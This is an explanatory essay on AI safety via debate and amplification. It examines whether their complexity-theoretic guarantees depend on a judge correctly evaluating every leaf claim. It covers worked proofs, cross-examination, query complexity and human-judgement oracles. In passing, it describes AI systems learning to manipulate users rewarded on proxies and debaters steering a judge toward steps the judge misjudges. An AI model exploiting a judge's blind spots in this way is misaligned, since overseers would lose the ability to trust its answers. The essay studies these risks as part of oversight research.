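# Whether debate and amplification guarantees assume judges can evaluate every atomic step

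## Debate, amplification and the complexity classes behind them

Debate and amplification are proposals that OpenAI researchers published in 2018 for training an AI system on work that its human supervisors cannot judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a limited judge. In amplification, a person works on a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of the AI system being trained. Both proposals come with an argument from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. According to this argument, a judge who can check only small steps can still, with the right help, reach correct answers to very hard questions.

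Debate and amplification both address the lack of a training signal, meaning feedback that tells a system how well it did, for some tasks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that people can do themselves, such as labelling photographs, where the system learns to copy their labels. People can't do a backflip in a robot's body, but they can tell a good one from a bad one, so the system can learn from their judgments. Other tasks are too hard for people either to do or to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls these tasks "beyond human scale" and mentions economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. One could wait several years to see how the economy fared, but feedback that slow is hard to learn from. One could instead reward something measurable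 that usually goes along with the real goal, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but a capable system may then learn to manipulate the users.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a more everyday example, a long legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer can read any clause of it, but paying one to read the whole contract for a single training example would be far too expensive. The worry has persisted as AI systems have improved since 2018. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the possibility that people will be unable to judge efficiently what very capable systems do.

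### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues define the basic game in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

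The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debaters learn by self-play, improving by playing against themselves as the strongest Go programs do. After training, the developers need only the first two steps, asking the question and taking the answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also expect to train a second model to predict the human's verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. "The judge" can therefore mean a person or this model.

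Irving and colleagues' hope depends on the claim that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the process with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who sees only "Alaska" can't tell whether there is a better option, but a judge who can rank any two destinations can now compare them, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because they have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's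 certainty is a bad signal for stopping. The judge might have been sure of Bali after the second statement, having forgotten about the passport, and sure of Alaska after the third, not knowing about the expedited service.

Most of what the debaters could say about the choice never comes up, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers or the merits of Hawaii. All possible arguments and replies form a tree, which branches wherever a debater has more than one thing to say. With ten plausible replies at each of twenty turns, the tree has 10²⁰ paths, and the judge sees only one of them, twenty statements long. That path is evidence about the whole tree because Alice had every incentive to pick her strongest line. If that line fails, her weaker ones presumably fail too. The same reasoning lets an amateur guess from a single game which of two Go professionals is better, without understanding the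 moves.

The inference requires strict rules. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose immediately, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and she has abandoned the line she chose. That would seem harsh in a conversation between people. The inference also requires strong debaters, because we can learn little from a careless Alice's choice of path about the paths she overlooked.

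Other arguments look long because each step depends on the one before. Debate shortens these by repeated halving. Alice states where the argument stands at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they do the same with that half. Ten rounds reduce a thousand-step argument to a single step. The judge must settle this final claim, called the leaf claim, without further help.

### P, NP and PSPACE

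Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?" for every possible number. It studies how the work needed to answer a question grows as the question gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For a question 100 symbols long, *n*³ steps is a million, while an exponential 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could carry out.

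**P** is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two numbers share a common factor. Euclid's algorithm does this with at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Complexity theorists conventionally treat P as the class of problems that are feasible in practice.

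**NP** contains the problems where a yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is deciding whether some way of setting a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. All known methods may have to search through exponentially many settings, but a setting that works, called a witness, is easy to check.

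**PSPACE** is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, with no limit on time. Memory goes much further than time because a computer can reuse it. For example, a machine can count the primes among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits by testing about 10⁶⁰ numbers one by one, while storing only the current number, the running count and a little scratch work. Working out perfect play in a game with a polynomial limit on its length, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns, is also in PSPACE.

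Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Specialists widely suspect that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has even proved that P and PSPACE differ.

### The ladder of quantifiers

To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads a statement and returns true or false. They place no limit on the debaters' computing power. The problems the judge can decide then depend on how the debaters supply its input.

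With no debaters, the judge answers the question *q* directly. The result is *H*(*q*), and the solvable problems are those in P.

Now suppose one system proposes an *x* for the judge to check, so the judge can confirm solutions that it could not have found itself. The answer to the question *q* is yes if there is an *x* that the judge accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). Such an *x* is called a witness, and the class is NP.

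When Alice has an opponent, Bob, she picks *x*, hoping for a yes from the judge, and he sees *x* and picks *y*, hoping for a no. Alice can force a win exactly when there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge still says yes: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). The short version of the holiday debate has this form. Here *x* is a destination, *y* is a rival, and *H* says yes if *x* is at least as good as *y*. Alice can force a win only by naming the best destination, although the judge never compares more than two. Each further turn adds a quantifier, "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob.

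| Turns | What the game decides | Class | Comparable kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Learning from human answers |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning from human verdicts |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-turn games |
| *n*, fixed | *n* alternating quantifiers, then *H* | ΣₙP | Games of *n* turns |
| polynomial in the length of *q* | polynomially many alternating quantifiers, then *H* | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

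The classes Σ₂P, Σ₃P and so on are levels of the polynomial hierarchy. *H* is a polynomial-time algorithm in every row, and only the number of turns grows.

The last row is Theorem 1 of the debate paper. For any problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomially many steps, with both debaters playing optimally, answers every instance of *L* correctly. The proof is two lines long, and its requirements for the judge are easy to miss.

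### Amplification

Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent. A person decomposes a question too hard to answer alone into smaller questions whose answers would help. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their replies into an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the original question and that answer, learning to produce directly what the person and the copies produced together. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. The model learns to answer simple questions first, which helps the person answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns those too. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The method assumes that people can decompose the questions that matter.

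Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they note that the two proposals match two standard definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to adversarial games of polynomial length. Amplification corresponds to recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure repeatedly calls itself on smaller questions. The resulting tree may have exponentially many branches, but a machine can work through them one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it only needs to store a single path at once. A game has the same recursive structure, because whether a position is won depends on whether the positions one move later are won.

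Debate and amplification match only loosely in practice. If the judge can compare pairs of destinations, debate settles the question of where to go on holiday in two turns. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds for a thousand destinations.

### Oracles, completeness and soundness

*H* is an algorithm whose code anyone can inspect, but nobody can write a person down as a program. We can only ask a person questions and note the replies. Formal papers therefore represent the person as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the oracle as a function from strings of some fixed length to a single bit, and let it stand for human judgement together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. The debaters and the judge can all consult it. The judge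 does this by asking a real human rater, while the debaters use what they learned in training to predict what the rater would say.

Debate needs two debaters because of the oracle. The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier (the formal papers' word for the judge) of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But that theorem requires a computation spelled out in full mathematical detail, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that it does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. The corresponding result for two competing provers, DEBATE = PSPACE, does carry over.

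Two properties define what it means for such a protocol to work. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim wins. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and the definition fixes two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it.

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes and Alice follows the protocol, the judge says yes with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
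- Soundness: if the right answer is no and Bob follows the protocol, the judge says yes with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

"Whatever" includes strategies with unlimited computing power. If the oracle always gives the same reply to the same question, *c* can be 1 and *s* can be 0, so the honest side never loses. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*.

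Both properties assume a capable, honest debater. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because it requires the two models to have equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, and one of them to be truthful. These conditions on the debaters have drawn more attention than the conditions on the judge, which also matter a great deal. Under suitable assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of questions put to the human to a constant, however long the computation, so the outcome can depend on human judgement of a single step.

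In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also list among the model's simplifications that its judges are limited but free of error. A 2020 forum post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, states a similar assumption, that a human can reliably solve any problem in P. One commenter objected that real people cannot. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, for example, and no person can do it. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a question, but a person has a fixed amount of time, memory and knowledge.

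In *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the paper, Amodei and Irving acknowledged that people might be poor judges even after the debaters have zoomed in on the simplest facts in dispute, either because they are biased or because they are not smart enough. Debate is plainly built to save judges time, but it is less clear how it helps a judge who has plenty of time to consider one short claim and still cannot tell whether it is true. What must be true of the leaf claim and the judge for the guarantee to hold?

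## Where the proofs use the judge's verdict on a single step

A debate small enough to follow in full shows where debate relies on the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting primes. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and Bob disputes it. The judge can add and can tell whether any single number up to 16 is prime, but does not have time to test all sixteen.

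Alice first has to split her total into two counts, one for 1 to 8 and one for 9 to 16. The judge checks that they add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. Suppose she answers four and three. Bob, who knows the true counts, says the count for 9 to 16 is false, and Alice has to split that range in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob's choice |
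|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four rounds, Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the lie elsewhere. If she had answered five and two at the start, Bob would have followed the lower half. If she had answered three and four, both halves would have been false and Bob could have followed either. In the lower half, he would have ended at a prime number that she denied was prime. Her counts have to add up at every level, so she can move the error but not remove it. If she had truthfully claimed six, she could have given true counts all the way down, and Bob would have had no false half to follow.

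The judge's share of the work grows slowly. For all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does one addition per round and tests a single number at the end. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for finding the exact count takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n* digits, or about 10³⁰ here.

### The induction and its base case

The proof uses induction to show that Bob can win from any range for which Alice has given a false count. It first proves the smallest case, then shows that every larger case follows from a smaller one.

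- **Base case.** The range contains one number. Alice has called it prime or not prime, and she is wrong. The judge recognises this and rules for Bob.
- **Inductive step.** The range is longer, and we suppose that Bob can win from any falsely counted range half as long. Alice's count *c* differs from the true count *t*. She splits it so that *c*₁ + *c*₂ = *c*, while the true counts of the two halves satisfy *t*₁ + *t*₂ = *t*. If both of her new counts were right, *c* would equal *t*. At least one is therefore false, and Bob picks that half and wins from there.

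In the inductive step, the judge only has to add. If the claim about a range is false, the claim about at least one of its halves must also be false, and nobody has to decide whether any number is prime to show this. The judge decides that only in the base case, where the proof assumes the judge gets it right. If the judge had thought 15 was prime, Alice would have won with her answer of seven.

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the same kind of result for any computation that a machine carries out in *T* steps. Instead of a count, Alice states the machine's configuration halfway through, meaning the full contents of its memory and its position in the program. She and Bob then halve the computation repeatedly, as they would a long argument. If Alice's final answer is false, one of the two halves is wrong whatever configuration she states, and Bob finds out which by running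 the machine himself. When only two neighbouring configurations remain, the judge checks whether the machine's rules lead from one to the other, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement.

The inductive step can fail too, because it assumes that a false claim has at least one false part, as a false sum does. Irving and colleagues consider a debate in which Alice summarises several lines of evidence for an answer and Bob may challenge her at any point. They write that this works perfectly when the evidence combines through a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure that it works in general.

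Irving and colleagues also describe a case where the proof fails. Suppose the question is how a random process will typically turn out, and Alice describes one run of it. She can choose the chance events so that each step is plausible but the whole run is extremely improbable, such as a thousand coin tosses that all come up heads. Bob has no false half to point to, and a judge who rules correctly on every step still accepts a misleading answer. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the proof, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game. Correct verdicts on single steps are therefore not enough unless the whole also depends on its parts in the right way.

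In the primes example, the debaters can easily name a range such as 9 to 16, and the judge can easily understand it. But if the debate were about the average of some quantity over a large set of data, Alice and Bob would need to divide the data into smaller and smaller groups, and Irving and colleagues note that the judge would have to understand how the debaters specify these groups.

A judge can decide a debate without holding all of it in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three neighbouring ones at a time. The PSPACE result still holds for this judge as long as each statement is reasonably short. Similarly, an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and then counting the score. However, Irving and colleagues suspect that people limited to a few statements at a time would make more mistakes.

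### A different judge for each problem

Theorem 1 of the debate paper covers every problem in PSPACE, which can give the impression that a single competent judge would do for all of them. The order of its quantifiers is different:

for every problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge *H* such that optimal debate before *H* solves *L*.

The judge is chosen after the problem and may depend on it. Even if each problem has a suitable judge, it doesn't follow that a particular judge is suitable for every problem.

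The proof starts from a problem *L* and uses a textbook theorem to rewrite *L* as a string of alternating quantifiers followed by a polynomial-time check. That check becomes the judge, *H*. For the primes, *H* is a procedure that adds and tests for primality. For Go, it is one that applies the rules and counts the score. In each case the judge has the required skill because the proof defines the judge to fit the problem. Developers who want to use debate start instead with the people available as judges and want to know which questions those people can settle.

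In a sense, one judge suffices for all of PSPACE, because every problem in the class can be translated into deciding whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Once the debaters have chosen values for all the variables, the judge only has to work out whether the formula comes out true, which takes patience and very little knowledge. But the translation differs from problem to problem and requires an exact definition of the problem, which nobody has for the question of whether an economic policy is wise.

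What does follow for a fixed human judge *H*? Suppose the rules and the number of turns are fixed as well. If both debaters play optimally, the debate answers yes to exactly those questions *q* for which

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

is true. This holds for good and bad judges alike. A judge who always rules for Alice makes the formula true for every *q*, so optimal debate before that judge answers yes to everything. The debate has then solved a problem perfectly, but it is the problem that the judge's verdicts define. Whether those answers are also true is a further question about the judge, and the theorem does not settle it. Someone who wants to rely on debate with human judges has to answer it separately for each kind of question.

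Irving and colleagues treat this issue as a matter of the judge's skill. They take the PSPACE argument to indicate a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. Their main worry in that passage is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his refutation may rest on premises that he and Alice accept but the judge does not.

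They suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among judges, more weight for better judges, and training. They add that it might be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence. This last suggestion seems the most useful, given the order of the quantifiers. A person can be well above the threshold for counting primes and below it for a question in another field, so a single measure of a judge's ability would not be very informative.

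### One leaf seen, many leaves at stake

The judge sees only one leaf claim in any debate but may need to be able to judge others correctly too. Whether the judge must be able to evaluate every atomic step depends on which debater is honest. The argument below is a deduction from the rules of the game.

An honest Alice defends the true count of six and splits it truthfully at every level. Bob knows she is right but wants to win, and in each round he can choose either half. In four rounds he can reach any of the sixteen numbers. Alice can be sure of winning only if the judge would rule correctly on all sixteen, although the judge will rule on just one. If Bob knows of a single number that the judge would get wrong, he can win by choosing the halves that lead to it.

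The completeness proof in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper has the same structure. They write that an honest Alice passes every check "no matter which bits" Bob chooses, where each bit selects a half, so the claim covers every step Bob could reach. In the count up to 200 binary digits, he can choose from about 10⁶⁰ leaves. Testing the judge on a random sample of them would give limited assurance, because Bob does not choose at random.

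If a true claim has several good arguments, Alice can defend it with one whose steps the judge will follow. She then needs correct verdicts only on the leaves that Bob can reach within that argument. She has no such choice in the counting game, because each range has only one true count.

If Alice is lying and Bob is honest, Bob's task looks much easier. He needs only one false leaf that he can reach and that the judge recognises as false. If he can steer the debate to 15, it does not matter whether the judge would have been right about 11 or 14.

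But Alice decides where the false leaves are. To defend a count of seven primes, she needs to pass off only one of the ten non-primes as a prime. If she tells the truth about all the other numbers, Bob has only one false leaf to challenge, and the judge has to recognise that it is false. To be sure of winning against every version of the lie, Bob needs a judge who can recognise any of the ten as non-prime. If Alice might also claim that there are only five primes, the judge must be able to recognise each of the six real primes too, since she could deny any of them.

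In other problems a lie may be harder to contain. If a false claim forces the liar into errors in many places, the honest challenger can pick whichever error the judge finds easiest to see. The demand on the judge therefore depends on how the argument divides. In exact terms:

| Honest debater | What the honest debater needs from the judge |
|---|---|
| Defender of a true claim | A correct verdict on every leaf to which the opponent can steer |
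| Challenger of a false claim | A correct verdict on one reachable false leaf, for each way in which the opponent could build the false argument |

Both cases also assume that the judge draws the right conclusion from the verdict on the leaf. Under the rules of debate, a debater loses if one of their points is refuted, however many others they have made. People are not used to this rule. Irving and colleagues point out that judges in competitive debating penalise a side that leaves some of its opponent's arguments unanswered. In their example, Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. A human judge may accept her refutation and still side with Bob.

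Arguments from probability complicate the rule further. Several weak pieces of evidence can together strongly support a conclusion, so Alice should not lose just because one piece is weak. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. The judge then has to decide whether the stated confidence was too high, and Irving and colleagues expect many people to find this difficult.

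### Cross-examination

Halving lets the judge skip most of the computation, but it can still leave a lot to read. In every round, Alice states a complete configuration of the machine, including the contents of its memory, and the judge checks that it is valid. If the memory is large, each of these statements is long.

Cross-examination removes most of this reading. It lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of either debater, which cannot communicate with each other, and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. Separate copies are easy to make if the debaters are language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the same model several times, or removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input before asking the question.

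With these rules, Alice can write out the entire computation at once. Bob names one place where she has made a mistake, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries on which it depends. In the counting example, Alice could write down a running total of the primes up to each number:

0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7

Bob points to the fifteenth entry. The judge looks at the fourteenth and fifteenth entries, sees that the total goes from 6 to 7, and has to decide whether 15 is prime. This takes one exchange instead of four, and the judge no longer has to check any of the other sums, but the debate still ends with the same question about 15.

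The separate copies are meant to make evasion harder. Suppose Alice defends her answer of seven by saying there are five primes from 1 to 11 and two from 11 to 16. Both counts are right if both ranges include 11, but then the total counts it twice. If Bob attacks the count for the upper range, Alice can reply that the range includes 11. If he attacks the addition, she can reply that the upper range starts after 11. A copy of Alice that doesn't know which attack is coming has to choose one meaning. If it includes 11 in the upper range, the addition is wrong, and if it leaves 11 out, the upper count is wrong.

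According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate between debaters of unlimited power from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For computations of polynomial length, they prove that both debaters need not much more time than the computation itself takes. The judge's time then depends mainly on the length of a single question to the human, and hardly at all on the length of the computation.

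### How few bits the judge can read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, took this saving to its limit. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly, counting bits of both the question and the transcript. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be far longer than the part the judge reads.

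Their basic result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If a circuit with *s* gates solves the problem, then the judge needs to read at most log *s* + 3 bits, with the logarithm taken to base 2. The protocol is a cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
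2. Bob names a gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs, or accepts her work.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, which takes log *s* bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks them against the gate's table.

For a circuit with a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one.

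The same trick works on any polynomial-time judge. After the debate ends, Alice writes out, gate by gate, the computation the judge would have used to decide who won, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. A new judge checks only the gate that Bob names. Since the original judge's circuit has polynomially many gates, the number of bits the new judge reads grows only logarithmically with *n*, the length of the question.

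This gives one half of the paper's main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }

Here DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the problem *f*, and O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with polynomially long advice, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. The proof of the other half uses the fact that a judge who reads so few bits has only polynomially many places to look, whatever the debaters write. The debaters can leave out the rounds the judge never reads, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, can describe everything the judge might do.

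The number of bits the judge reads can't be reduced much further. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log *n* bits, and letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most a few. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a question of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is close to the lower bound, but the upper bound depends on the size of the old judge's circuit and is about 43 if the circuit has *n*² gates.

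They see the theorem as strong theoretical support for using debate to oversee AI systems, since a human judge would need to check only a few places in the transcript and each check can be extremely simple. The proof does show that the judge can read very little. But the checks are simple because the smallest steps of a circuit are gates with four-line tables, and reading fewer bits does not make the last step easier to understand.

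Circuits also have the advantage that a judge who knows the tables for AND and OR can evaluate every gate, whatever the circuit's size. This matters because the honest defender needs a correct verdict on every leaf that the opponent can reach. The leaves of the prime-counting debate can likewise all be judged with one test, which works for every number. By contrast, the smallest steps of an argument about a contract or a medical trial differ in kind. One might depend on the meaning of a clause and the next on a point of statistics, and being able to judge one is no evidence of being able to judge the other.

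Writing out the judge's computation also requires that everyone know the judge's circuit. That rules out a human judge, and the inner workings of a large language model are hardly more accessible to the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems in the 2026 paper, which are what happens to the number of queries when the judge is opaque and what happens when some queries are about human values.

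A human judgement that the debaters cannot break down into gates remains a single step. In an example from the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes Alice's decision about one study, human raters judge whether it has such a flaw. The review might involve hundreds of these decisions, and the debate reduces them to one. This reduction does not help a rater who knows too little about trial design to recognise the flaw.

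## Human judgement as an oracle, and how much error the theorems allow

Suppose one of the studies in the caffeine review has a serious methodological flaw that no human rater would recognise. Alice includes the study. Bob, who understands trial design better than the raters do, objects. The raters see nothing wrong, so Alice wins. A false claim has beaten a correct objection, but this does not count as a failure of soundness in the formal model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, because their model defines the right answer by what the raters would say.

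### How the oracle determines the right answer

The definition combines a machine *M* with the human-judgement oracle *O*. The machine stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. For the caffeine review, the instructions are to find the studies, drop any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Whenever an instruction calls for judgement, the machine puts a question to *O* and carries on with the reply. Its output on a question *x*, written *M*ᴼ(*x*), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The set *L* of questions whose right answer is yes is then simply

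*x* ∈ *L* if and only if *M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1.

Completeness and soundness both refer to *L*. They guarantee that the debate's verdict agrees with *M*ᴼ(*x*), whether or not the oracle's replies were true. If a rater doesn't understand a question and picks "no flaw" by default, that reply is still correct under the theorem.

Under this definition, an honest debater runs *M* and, at each judgement, predicts the reply a human would give. Bob knows that the study is flawed but that the raters would not agree that it is, so if he follows the protocol, he lets the study pass.

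To get from agreement to truth, we must also assume that these instructions, carried out with these people's judgements, lead to true answers. Buhl and colleagues state this assumption separately in their 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe in a particular setting. They first argue that a trained debater gives nearly the same answers as an ideal process, which they also call *M*. This process would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge every path. They then argue that the ideal process's answers are mostly true. They argue indirectly because nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth in the cases that matter. A mathematical proof can support the first step, but the second depends on facts about people.

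Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their 2023 results to problems whose solutions people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection". For these problems, debate can verify solutions with a constant amount of human judgement. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis could have found correct, which the paper describes as both a key requirement and a limitation. In their conclusion, they restate the scope as computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire transcript, and they ask how to go beyond it. Very capable AI systems may carry out computations that a person could not check from any transcript of feasible length.

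The theorems therefore help only with questions that the judge could answer using existing abilities, given enough time to reflect.

"Reflection" also has a narrower meaning in the model than in ordinary speech. *O* answers each question separately, and its answers never change. Someone who studied trial design for a year might learn to see flaws they had missed at first. The oracle cannot learn like this, so each question has to contain whatever a person needs to know to judge it. The computation is more like many people each answering one short question than one person thinking for a long time.

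### Why one prover is not enough

A result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, as saying that a result on interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a single prover, does not relativise, meaning that it is false for some oracles. Its proof rewrites a computation as algebraic equations, which let the verifier catch a lying prover by testing a few random points. An oracle is a black box, with no visible code to rewrite.

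If a single prover claims that a human would accept all thousand clauses of a contract, the judge has to put every clause to a human, because one unacceptable clause would make the claim false and the other 999 don't indicate where it is. Chen and colleagues describe a similar intuition behind a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that relativising proofs with a single prover do not exist for all computations. A second debater, Bob, can predict what the human would say about each clause and name an unacceptable one, so the judge only has to ask about the clause he names.

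Chen and colleagues prove that one prover is enough for robust computations, meaning those whose result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies changed. To change the result, a lying prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the replies, so random checks will probably find a false one. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the replies, 300 random checks will miss every false reply less than 5% of the time. Much of the proof deals with a different trick, in which the prover reports true replies to queries that the computation would never have made.

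Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every human answer would not mean much. They suggest that rephrasing each question or taking a majority vote among several people could make a task robust.

### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore make the oracle random in the second half of their 2023 paper. Each question has a fixed probability of being answered yes, and each answer is drawn independently.

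Alice now goes through the computation one step at a time. At each judgement, she states the probability that a human would say yes. She and Bob then draw the outcome together by each supplying a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies so that neither can react to the other's choice. The step counts as a yes if the fractional part of the sum is no larger than Alice's stated probability. This stops Alice from presenting a very unlikely run of events as typical. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he ends the debate there, and the judge puts that question to many raters.

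In the caffeine review, suppose Alice leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes this. Alice wins if the share of raters who report a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. The raters don't have to agree for this to work. But if the study is sound and three quarters of the raters are mistaken, 3/4 is still the correct probability for Alice to state. Asking more raters only gives a more accurate estimate of how many people make the mistake.

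Alice's probabilities will never be exactly right, and small errors can add up. In a computation of *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* at each step can change the final result substantially. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. If *O*′ is any other oracle, then

|P[*M*ᴼ(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*ᴼ′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any one question),

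where P stands for probability and the differences are differences in the probability of a yes. The number *K* measures how much the computation can magnify a small change in human judgement.

A plan might approve a contract only if a human accepts all of its hundred clauses. If the human is certain to accept each clause, approval is certain. If the probability of acceptance drops to 99% for each clause, the probability of approval drops to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A change of one percentage point moves the result by 63 points, so *K* is at least 63. If the plan instead picks one clause at random and reports the human's verdict on it, a one-point change moves the result by only one point, and *K* is about 1.

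The number of human replies in the protocol grows with *K*². If *K* stays fixed, the number doesn't depend on the length of the computation, *T*, but the protocol saves human replies only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. The constants are also large. As printed, the protocol for *K* = 1 has the judge collect about 20 million replies to the one disputed question, though a sharper analysis could probably reduce this. The honest side wins a single debate with probability at least 3/5.

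The Lipschitz inequality also gives some idea of how much human error the condition could tolerate. Let *O*′ be an imaginary oracle that always gives the true answer. If human judgement is within one percentage point of *O*′ on every question, then relying on people shifts the result by less than *K* points. But the inequality uses the largest difference on any one question, so if everybody gets a single question wrong, that difference is 100 points and the inequality no longer limits how far the result can shift.

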